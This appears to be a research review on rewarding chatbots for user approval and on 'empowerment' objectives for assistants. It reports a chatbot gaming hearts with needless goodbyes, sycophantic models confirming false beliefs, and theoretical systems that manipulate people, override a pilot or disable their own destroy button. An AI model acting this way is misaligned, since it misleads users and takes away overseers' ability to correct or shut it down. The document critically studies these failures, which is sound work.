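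Predicting hearts was the easier part. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they also predicted whether people would come back. New users who gave hearts to a share of answers 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only an association, since people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

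For the main test, the researchers randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how heavily predicted hearts were weighted during training.

| Measure | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers, approximately | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | — | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

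Random assignment shows that the training caused the increase in hearts. The size of the smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person can send many.

Answers became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the version with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without this training.

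Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The user may have meant the heart for the whole conversation, but the system credited only the last message. As a result, the chatbot learned to say goodbye without first having a pleasant conversation. Crediting Ann's walk with the pleasure of her coffee would be a similar error about timing.

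The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing requests. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct the penalties for refusals. They found that giving hearts less weight was the simplest way to limit the false goodbyes, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

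We can't tell from the test whether people were better off with the more cheerful chatbot, because the helpfulness score came from a model of expert annotators' preferences, not from anything users reported later. Users also gave hearts to only 0.1 per cent of answers, so hearts provide no direct evidence of how people felt about the rest.

### Flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people who asked a sycophantic AI model about conflicts in their own lives were less willing to repair the relationship, yet rated its answers more highly. In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues add that models endorse questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do, and that sycophantic models make users more dependent.

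Cheng and colleagues ran experiments, so they could show that the flattery caused the change. But they measured people's intentions, and someone unwilling to apologise just after a conversation may still apologise a week later. A person in the right may also have no reason to apologise.

In 2025, Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial that measured well-being over a longer period. Participants readily followed personal advice from an AI model but did not end up with better well-being. So a person's willingness to take advice, like a high rating for it, is weak evidence that the advice helped.

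### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They describe a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Cannell wants AI systems to increase empowerment in a different sense, which is a person's influence over future states, measured in bits. Someone can have little of this influence without being situationally disempowered, such as a prisoner who may still understand their situation and act on their own values. The reverse is also possible, since a millionaire with a lot of influence would be situationally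 disempowered if a chatbot falsely convinced them that their family was spying on them.

A single conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot, for example by asking it who is right in a quarrel and accepting its verdict.
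- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings checked were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating counts as a match even when a person rated the case severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise rates.

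Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were less common but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

These rates vary widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks for advice about a partner.

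The chatbot seldom invented false information. More often, it confirmed what the user already believed or expressed certainty about things it couldn't know, such as another person's feelings. Users usually asked for this, wanting to know whether they were in the wrong or what to say next, and they rarely objected to the answer.

In a smaller number of conversations, the researchers found signs that a distortion had happened. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted people because of false beliefs Claude had supported, and most of them still held those beliefs. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to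 say so.

### Ratings of flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. This held across topics, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more favourably than failed attempts to write code.

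Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. Ratings were above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to lower their rating.

This limits how much a system can learn by asking later. A user will probably judge a message that started a quarrel more accurately the next morning than the night before, but a user who still believes in a conspiracy may give the same thumbs-up again.

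As with the shopping chatbots, a high rating could still fairly measure how pleasant the conversation was. But a user who approved a message because they expected a reconciliation was wrong, and a thumbs-up doesn't show how much of the approval came from enjoyment rather than from that expectation.

These findings are correlational. Users choose which conversations to rate, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People looking for reassurance may also give more thumbs-ups, whatever the chatbot says. The share of rated conversations with these problems rose during 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models caused the increase or different people had started to leave ratings.

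### Does a preference model pass the problem on?

Developers often train a chatbot on scores from a preference model (a reward function learned from comparisons) instead of directly on each thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage disempowering ones.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. For each, they generated 32 answers and had another Claude model judge which were disempowering. A direct moral verdict might count as disempowering, while a reply that helped users consider their own values would not. They then used the preference model to choose the best answer from increasingly large groups of these answers.

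Suppose half of the possible answers are disempowering, and a preference model picks the best answer from a randomly sampled group. If the model always scored disempowering answers lower than others, it would pick one only when the whole group was disempowering, which would happen 1 time in 4 with two answers and 1 time in 16 with four. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would pick a disempowering answer half the time, whatever the size of the group.

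Anthropic's preference model behaved more like the indifferent one. As the groups grew, the share of disempowering answers it chose did not change substantially. It did not show the strong preference for such answers that users' ratings might have suggested, but training a chatbot with it wouldn't have taught the chatbot to avoid them either.

This is a controlled test of the preference model, because the set of answers stayed the same and only the pressure to choose high-scoring ones changed. It can't measure how often the problem arises in practice, since the researchers selected prompts that would provoke it. The judge was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes on answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

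Sharma and colleagues say their results could mean that training on short-term preferences encourages answers people would later reject, or that people have a lasting desire to defer. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may want help and be glad afterwards that they asked. Patients defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference harmful in itself. They call it disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. Expressions of regret are therefore better evidence than the chatbot's willingness to decide for someone that a thumbs-up was misleading, but they are also much rarer.

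Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ between chatbots, because chatbots behave differently and attract different users. They published their classification instructions, so other developers could repeat the analysis.

### Attempts to use longer-term signals

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, experts from seven platforms agreed that many social media platforms already use surveys about individual posts in their rankings, and that this can improve retention. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement still has the most influence on rankings. Platforms that earn money from advertising also have a reason to keep people watching.

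Anderson and colleagues propose that chatbot developers offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Developers would judge it by outcomes such as whether users regretted its advice or made progress towards their goals. Users could ask it to carry out a task, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would. It would have to explain any disagreement with the user, who could overrule it.

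A coaching mode would be much harder to train than one trained to earn hearts. If someone's relationship improves over three months, a developer can't easily tell which of several hundred replies helped, or whether any did. Anderson and colleagues recognise this difficulty and warn that training tends to drift back towards whatever signal is plentiful. They also note that users complained both when ChatGPT flattered them and when a later version seemed cold. A person who turns on the coaching mode is choosing in advance, like someone who sets a screen-time limit, and may want to turn it off when the assistant disagrees with them.

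## Theory: whether more options can stand in for unknown long-term goals

A system has even less to learn from when a goal is decades away than when a relationship improves over three months. Cannell proposes that the assistant increase the person's options instead of trying to learn such distant goals. This works only if a machine can calculate how many options someone has, and if plans that increase those options also help the person achieve their goals.

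### Measuring options in bits

The exact definition of empowerment borrows from the theory of communication. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the environment into the future. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information the actions could carry:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')=\max_{p(a)}\sum_{a,\,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s'\mid a')}$$

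Here $a$ is an action or a sequence of actions, and $p(s'\mid a)$ is the probability that it leads from the current state $s$ to the later state $s'$. The mutual information $I(A;S')$ is how much an observer could learn about the action by seeing the resulting state. It depends on $p(a)$, how often the agent takes each action, and the maximum is taken over all possible choices of $p(a)$.

Suppose a person can reliably walk into any of four rooms. The sum is largest when they choose each room a quarter of the time. Each room then contributes $\tfrac14\log_2 4=0.5$ bits, for a total of 2 bits. If only one room is open, every action has the same result, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the person has 0 bits. Unreliable actions count for less. With two rooms and a 10 per cent chance of ending up in the wrong one, the person has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

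The result also depends on which differences between outcomes count. Klyubin and colleagues calculated that an agent that can reach 61 cells in five steps on an endless grid has 5.9 bits of empowerment. When they added a box that the agent could push, its empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.8 bits, because the box's final position became part of the outcome. If the agent's sensor did not register the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.9 bits. The calculation does not depend on whether the agent has any use for the box. An assistant could therefore raise someone's empowerment by giving them movable objects they have no use for, if its designer had included those objects in the description of the state.

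Channel capacity covers everything an agent could do in principle, which can be far more than it could do in practice. As Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, some sequence of keystrokes you could type now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation treats you as having that control, even though you have no way of working out which keys to press.

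Effective empowerment avoids this by computing the same mutual information with $p(a)$ set to how often the person actually takes each action, instead of maximising over $p(a)$. Someone who goes to room 3 on 70 per cent of days and to each of the other three on 10 per cent has an effective empowerment of 1.36 bits. Someone who always goes to room 3 has 0 bits, even if all four doors are open. Effective empowerment leaves out the impossible keystrokes, but a settled preference can look like a lack of power, and an assistant could raise the measure by making someone's choices more erratic.

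### Where options and goals agree

Suppose a corridor forks. One branch leads to four rooms and the other to one, and a person will settle in one of the five. If we know nothing about their tastes, each room is equally likely to be their favourite, so the branch with four rooms is the better choice 4 times in 5.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state, roughly, as the best utility an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each room's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of four rooms averages 0.8 and a single room averages 0.5. Turner and colleagues showed that in environments with certain symmetries, a patient agent does best under most reward functions by going where more final outcomes remain available.

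"Most" here means most of the reward functions we get by shuffling utilities among the outcomes. Someone whose favourite is the fifth room is in the minority however patient they are, and an assistant that counts rooms would send them the wrong way. Real goals also aren't shuffled at random; the fifth room might be the person's home, for example.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with randomly selected desires lean towards choices that give them more choices later, towards leaving less to chance, and towards keeping their current desires. He found no such bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed as useful for almost any goal. Gallow concluded that the biases he did find offer weak support at best for the fear that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

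His criticism weakens Cannell's proposal too, because Cannell treats money and health as general-purpose options. They often are, but the evidence comes from what people do with money and health, not from a theorem about random desires. An assistant would still need to know something about human goals to tell useful resources from useless ones.

Cannell similarly argues that a system that correctly handled its growing uncertainty about someone's values would eventually spread its belief over a very wide range of utility functions. Maximising empowerment would then be equivalent to maximising utility across that range. At the fork, this is sound advice for an assistant that knows nothing about the person's values. But bits may not be the right unit. Going from four rooms to eight raises empowerment from 2 bits to 3, but raises the average utility of the best room only from 0.80 to 0.89.

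### The hall with one-way doors

Cannell makes the mathematical claim that the best plan for a person's power becomes the best plan for their utility as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. This goes further than advice for the fork.

To test this, suppose the person has reached the hall and its four doors open only one way, so anyone who enters a room stays there. In the hall, the person can bring about five outcomes, counting staying put, so their empowerment is $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. In any room, it is 0. This person wants to be in room 3, where they get 1 unit of utility per step. They get none anywhere else.

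Their best plan is to walk into room 3 at once, but the plan with the most power is to stay in the hall forever, because each step there adds 2.3 bits and each step in a room adds none. The two plans differ at every discount factor. The person loses $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ units by staying in the hall, and this loss grows with patience, from 9 at $\gamma=0.9$ to 99 at $\gamma=0.99$.

A weaker version of the claim holds. A developer could have the assistant maximise the power the person has on one fixed date, then leave them alone. If the date is ten steps away, the person waits in the hall for ten steps, then enters room 3 and gets a share $\gamma^{10}$ of the utility they could otherwise have had. That share is 35 per cent at $\gamma=0.9$, 90 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$ and 99 per cent at $\gamma=0.999$. A very patient person therefore loses almost nothing by gathering options first, provided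 their goals can be postponed and they live long after the date. Cannell acknowledges that death limits how patient people can be, and expects future technology to remove that limit.

Whether the hall is a problem in practice depends on what the assistant controls. Much useful help resembles a case where two of the four doors are locked and the assistant can only unlock them. Unlocking both raises the person's empowerment from 1.6 bits to 2.3, the person walks into room 3, and nobody is worse off.

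An assistant that could also lock doors would not lock all four, because someone who can't leave the hall has 0 bits of empowerment. To maximize the person's empowerment over time, it needs them to stay in the hall while the doors remain usable. It could persuade them that the hall is nicer than any room, or keep giving them reasons to wait. It might also block a single route to a place with few options, as an assistant with a short planning horizon did in a simulated maze test by Franzmeyer and colleagues that Cannell describes.

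### Changing the person instead of helping them

Readers of Cannell's post had seen this danger. Charlie Steiner compared the development of a person's values to water running downhill. Some of it settles in a nearby pond, but too many rivers lead to the ocean, and "being in the ocean means forgetting where you started". He argued that an AI system whose only goal was to make him powerful would have an incentive to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake, and that a kind person and a sadist would end up the same.

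Cannell replied that the best path to power is different for each person, because it depends on where they start. He also argued that a system maximising someone's long-term empowerment has no incentive to change their long-term goals, though it might have one to make them more patient. In the hall, however, the system does have an incentive to change the person's goal, because nothing else would keep them there. The person who wants room 3 is already patient, and more patience would not make them more willing to stay.

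Cannell's other defence was that a system has to preserve a person's identity for "their" empowerment to mean anything. Steiner answered that a powerful search would get around this constraint by selecting the future being with the most control that still barely passed the test for being that person.

Steven Byrnes illustrated the problem with two ways the system could spend a Monday. It could gather resources to give the person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash them to be hungrier for power, so that they gather more resources themselves for the rest of their life. Both leave the person with more power from Tuesday on, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would distinguish between them.

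Cannell replied that a system more capable than people could create wealth for someone faster by doing the work itself than by changing them. That may be true of wealth, but it doesn't help with the hall, where the person's own decision is the only thing that lowers their power. Cannell concedes more in his post, where he describes using "clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment as fairly easy for such a system, and predicts that it would eventually want to change parts of our minds. He expects those changes to be in our long-term interest because he expects power and long-term interest to converge, which is the point in dispute.

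He also accepts that maximising only our empowerment might lose some human values, though not most. He thinks the lost values would be the ones most likely to drift anyway. Byrnes responded that these are also the ones that determine whether the far future is worth having. He argued that people want fun for its own sake, and that a system that treated fun only as a means to power would pursue different things for us than we want.

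Cannell and Steiner disagree partly about what happens when empowerment is strongly optimised. Cannell notes that friendship, status and play all tend to increase people's power, and argues that empowerment is an unusually robust target. Steiner compares this to saying that because music is easy to compress, a machine that maximised compressibility would write good music. Things people value may score well on such a measure without coming near its maximum.

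### Wanting fewer options

Another reader, JenniferRM, asked what an empowerment-maximising system would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, she decided that she had lived long enough. Cannell replied that a system maximising only her empowerment would always oppose that decision, though it might no longer be able to stop her if it had already made her powerful enough. A system that served humanity as a whole might accept her decision. JenniferRM still considered it a failure if she had to overpower or negotiate with the system to get something she might validly want. She added that the same problem would arise with any choice that lowered her power even slightly.

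Cannell later argued that preventing suicide is the right result. He imagined a happy man, Bob, who wants to die after a cosmic ray damages his brain. The earlier Bob would have wanted protection from this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. The argument is persuasive for Bob, but it relies on knowing what he valued before the accident. JenniferRM's case involves no injury and no earlier self who would object. A system that measured only power would treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, a system would need to know about the person's values, and the proposal was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. Cannell accepted that power and utility don't converge for people who want to die.

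Less drastic choices raise the same difficulty. Another commenter mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who get themselves tied to a tree. Both groups have very few options for a while, and that is part of what they chose. Cannell answered that the tourists trade one kind of power for another, since they come back with knowledge and a good story. This describes the environmentalists less well, because their protest depends on being unable to leave.

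Economists have studied both the wish for options and the wish to be without them. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. If they are unsure what they will want, they may prefer a longer menu. Under his conditions, they act as if they valued a menu $M$ by the best item on it, added up over the tastes they might turn out to have:

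$$V(M)=\sum_{z}\,\max_{x\in M}\,U(x,z)$$

Each $z$ is a possible future taste, and $U(x,z)$ includes how much weight the person gives that taste. Suppose someone thinks they will want room 3 with probability 0.9 and room 1 with probability 0.1, and the room they want is worth 1 unit. Access to room 3 alone is worth 0.9, and access to both is worth 1. Access to rooms 2 and 4 is worth nothing, though it provides as many bits of empowerment as access to rooms 1 and 3. Kreps's result supports Cannell's idea that uncertainty makes options valuable, but the value it assigns them depends on what the person might want, not on how many options there are.

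On this model, an extra option can never make anyone worse off. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped that assumption in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Their formula for the value of a menu is

$$W(M)=\max_{x\in M}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in M}v(y)$$

where $u$ is how good an item is by the person's own considered judgement and $v$ is how tempting it is. Take Alice, who walks past a doughnut shop on her way to a vegetarian café. Let lunch at the café have $u=8$ and $v=0$, and let the doughnut have $u=2$ and $v=4$. If the shop is closed, her menu is worth 8. If it is open, she still goes to the café, because 8 is more than $2+4$, but resisting the doughnut costs her 4 units and the menu is worth only 4. If the doughnut's temptation rises to 7, she gives in, and the menu is worth 2.

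Opening the shop raises Alice's empowerment from 0 bits to 1. An assistant that only adds options is therefore harmless to someone who chooses consistently, but it can harm someone with Alice's temptations, who might ask it to keep an option unavailable.

### Control without understanding

One commenter thought that channel capacity was fatally flawed as a goal. In their example, a system forces someone to sit in front of a box, encrypts everything they do and uses the resulting stream to decide the fate of the universe. Each action would lead to a different universe, so the person would have enormous empowerment, but they could not steer towards a universe they liked. The commenter added that this arrangement could score higher than a good one, because people with good values often choose to limit their own power. For example, they might want others to have some, or to be unable to destroy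 the sun with a typo.

Cannell's post offers a partial answer. For the cryptocurrency example, he suggests counting only the outcomes an agent could realistically reach, given the physical limits on its thinking. That would exclude the box if the system correctly modelled what the person can work out. But the definition of empowerment would then depend on a model of human thinking, and he leaves the details open.

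### A measure built from attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham supply such details in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They start from the capability to attain goals instead of the flow of information. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which they are in room 3. The capability of person $h$ to attain it from state $s$ is

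$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if everything has ended outside } g\\[2pt] \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_h^{g}(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a discount $\gamma_h$ for each step it takes. The expectation uses a model of how the person would behave if $g$ were their goal, including their mistakes and mistaken beliefs. The system does not try to find out which goal they really have. It adds up their capabilities over all possible goals to get their individual power:

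$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta=2$, so a goal the person attains half the time counts a quarter as much as one they always attain.

In the hall example, with $\gamma_h$ so close to 1 that we can ignore it, a person facing labelled doors can attain any of five goals, counting staying in the hall. Their individual power is $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits, the same as before. If four unlabelled buttons replace the doors, each leading to a different room, channel capacity is unchanged because each button still has its own result. But someone who wants room 3 now gets it only a quarter of the time, and their individual power falls to $\log_2(1+4\times\tfrac{1}{16})\approx 0.3$ bits. The encrypting box gives people little individual power for the same reason.

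The measure also penalises an excess of choice. Suppose a person makes Boltzmann errors with $\beta=3$ when choosing between rooms, and the room they want is worth 1 unit more than any other. Leaving out the goal of staying in the hall, the figures are:

| Rooms to choose from | Channel capacity (bits) | Chance of getting the room they want | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 87% | 1.6 |
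| 19 | 4.2 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 17% | 1.5 |

Heitzig and Potham proved that the best number of options in this setting is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, which is 19 here. A system maximising channel capacity would offer as many options as it could, while their system would stop at 19. That number depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

People's mistakes also give the system a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants the system to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.89 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks them to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The second request loses slightly more through delay and mistaken refusals than it gains by preventing errors. The system eventually obeys, because if it never carried out orders,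 the person would have no capability to attain either goal.

The same reasoning supports binding promises by the system. A person can plan better if they know how the system will respond to an order, so a system that values their capabilities will openly commit to its responses. Channel capacity doesn't depend on what the person believes, so a system that maximises it doesn't have this reason to make promises.

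### Many people over a long time

Cannell was unsure how to combine the empowerment of several people. He thought that maximising a single person's could be tragic and preferred to empower humanity broadly, but left open how to calculate the total. Heitzig and Potham propose

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. With $\xi=1$, two people who have 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, it falls to about $-0.1$. With $\xi=2$, taking one person's last bit can't be justified by any gain to three others who started with 1 bit each, and with $\xi=10$, not by any gain to 1,023 of them. Heitzig and Potham admit that this level of inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it by analogy with minimal individual rights.

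The system then looks ahead. Its long-term objective combines the aggregate power at each future time $u$:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

The system's own discount factor $\gamma_r$ sets how much the distant future counts, $\eta$ penalises ups and downs in power over time, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. The system is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher $L$, but it does not always choose the action with the highest. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because any formula will miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those to bad values.

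This objective still favours keeping people in the hall. With one person and $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, each step in the hall adds $2^{-2.3}=0.2$ to the sum the system minimises, while each step in a room adds 1. The proof about asking for confirmation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes $\gamma_r=0$, which means the system counts only the person's power at the moment it commits itself. A system with a higher $\gamma_r$ has a further reason to delay carrying out any irreversible order, since obeying ends the person's power to change their mind.

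The objective also doesn't rule out changing the person. It counts every possible goal, so the system gains nothing directly by giving someone a different one. But the system also predicts what people will do, and its earlier actions can affect that. If a conversation would make someone less likely to leave the hall, the conversation raises $L$. Heitzig and Potham expect a related form of manipulation, in which the system might mislead people about each other's intentions if that would make them cooperate better. They suggest adding a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs and the system's own model of how people behave.

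JenniferRM's objection also applies to Heitzig and Potham's analysis of an off switch. They consider a system that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, the system keeps the pause button working unless people depend on the system too much or would press the button too often. It disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently remove the help that makes people powerful. This would obstruct someone who wanted to live without the assistant for good. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases people's power. They ask for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

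The measure fails a simpler test, Alice's request to keep the doughnut shop closed. Suppose that when the shop is open, she reaches the café only half the time she means to. With the shop closed, she can attain one goal, lunch at the café, and has $\log_2 1=0$ bits. With it open, she can certainly get a doughnut and might get to the café, which gives her $\log_2(1+0.25)\approx 0.3$ bits. The system would open the shop because it treats the two goals as equally important.

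Heitzig and Potham mention a variant that could respect her request. The system would weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as it learned more. If Alice wants the café with probability 0.9 and the doughnut with probability 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.9 with the shop closed and about 0.33 with it open, so the system would leave it closed. But it would have to infer these weights from what Alice does and says, and half the time she intends to go to the café, she buys a doughnut instead.

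## Experiments with assistants that maximise a person's options

Researchers have tested several assistants that try to increase a person's options without learning which ones the person wants. These assistants use simpler measures than Heitzig and Potham's, and most have helped simulated people in small games. Two trials involved real people, who flew a simulated spacecraft or wrote computer programs.

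### Clearing a path

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person to fit through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that wrongly guesses that the person wants door B opens only B. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens B and C, which together lead everywhere the person could go.

The assistant in this approach maximises

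$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the person's estimated empowerment, and $c$ is the weight on it.

Du and colleagues first tested an assistant that maximises a person's options on a grid where a simulated person was hemmed in by blocks too heavy to move. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final positions of the person and the blocks. For comparison, a second assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Each figure below comes from 100 trials, and the step counts include only successful trials.

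| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

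When the goal-inference assistant failed, it had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about where they wanted to go, and the two stayed there until time ran out. The empowerment assistant didn't make this mistake, but it was slower, and goal inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

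Moving blocks away from a trapped person, like unlocking doors, helps them reach almost any goal on the grid. Success here shows that the method works in the easy case, where giving a person more options also helps them reach their goal.

### A copilot that would not land

Counting distinct outcomes doesn't work when positions vary continuously, and better estimates of empowerment were too slow for an assistant that had to learn while a person was using it. Du and colleagues therefore replaced empowerment with a proxy. The assistant simulates a few random futures from the current state and calculates the variance of their final states.

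Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Someone equally likely to end up at either end of a ten-metre corridor has two possible outcomes and a variance of 25. Someone equally likely to end up at any of eleven points spaced a metre apart along it has eleven possible outcomes but a variance of 10.

They tested the proxy with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls. It was not given the flags' location, but it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs and could replace an input when it rated another action sufficiently better. Two versions of the copilot learned from a reward for landing in the right place. One also received a bonus, weighted at 0.001, for the variance of the craft's final position in ten simulated flights.

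The bonus helped three of the four simulated pilots. A pilot who chose the wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed 31 per cent of attempts with the bonus copilot, 9 per cent with the other copilot and 12 per cent alone. For a pilot who tended to repeat the previous action, the two copilots did about equally well.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot without being told how the copilots differed. Du and colleagues varied which copilot people used first, because practice could have improved their results with the second. On average, players landed 33 per cent of the time with the bonus copilot and 17 per cent with the other one. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the game easier. They rated their control higher with it too, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions asked. Some said that the bonus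 copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

When Du and colleagues set the weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing landing altogether. A hovering craft can still go in many directions, but once it lands it can't go anywhere and the game is over. This is the same problem as in the hall with one-way doors, except that this copilot could physically stop the person from leaving.

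When a commenter on his 2022 post raised this result, Cannell replied that the game was too short for empowerment and the player's goal to converge. The commenter answered that the result still showed that empowerment is unsafe to maximise. Cannell has a point, because the game leaves out what makes landing useful on a real mission, where the crew might refuel and fly on. But if landing still ended the player's options, a longer game would give the copilot more reason to hover. The assistant has to foresee the options that landing opens up, and some decisions really do close off options for good.

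### Opening doors and blocking corridors

Du and colleagues' assistant needed a simulator to work out what might happen next. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from watching another agent, which they call the leader. They proposed three measures of the leader's choice:

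- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of those states, which also takes account of how likely each one is. If every action has a certain outcome, this equals the leader's effective empowerment over $n$ steps.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action. It is the easiest to calculate and looks only one step ahead.

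In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper stood on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, it did nothing useful.

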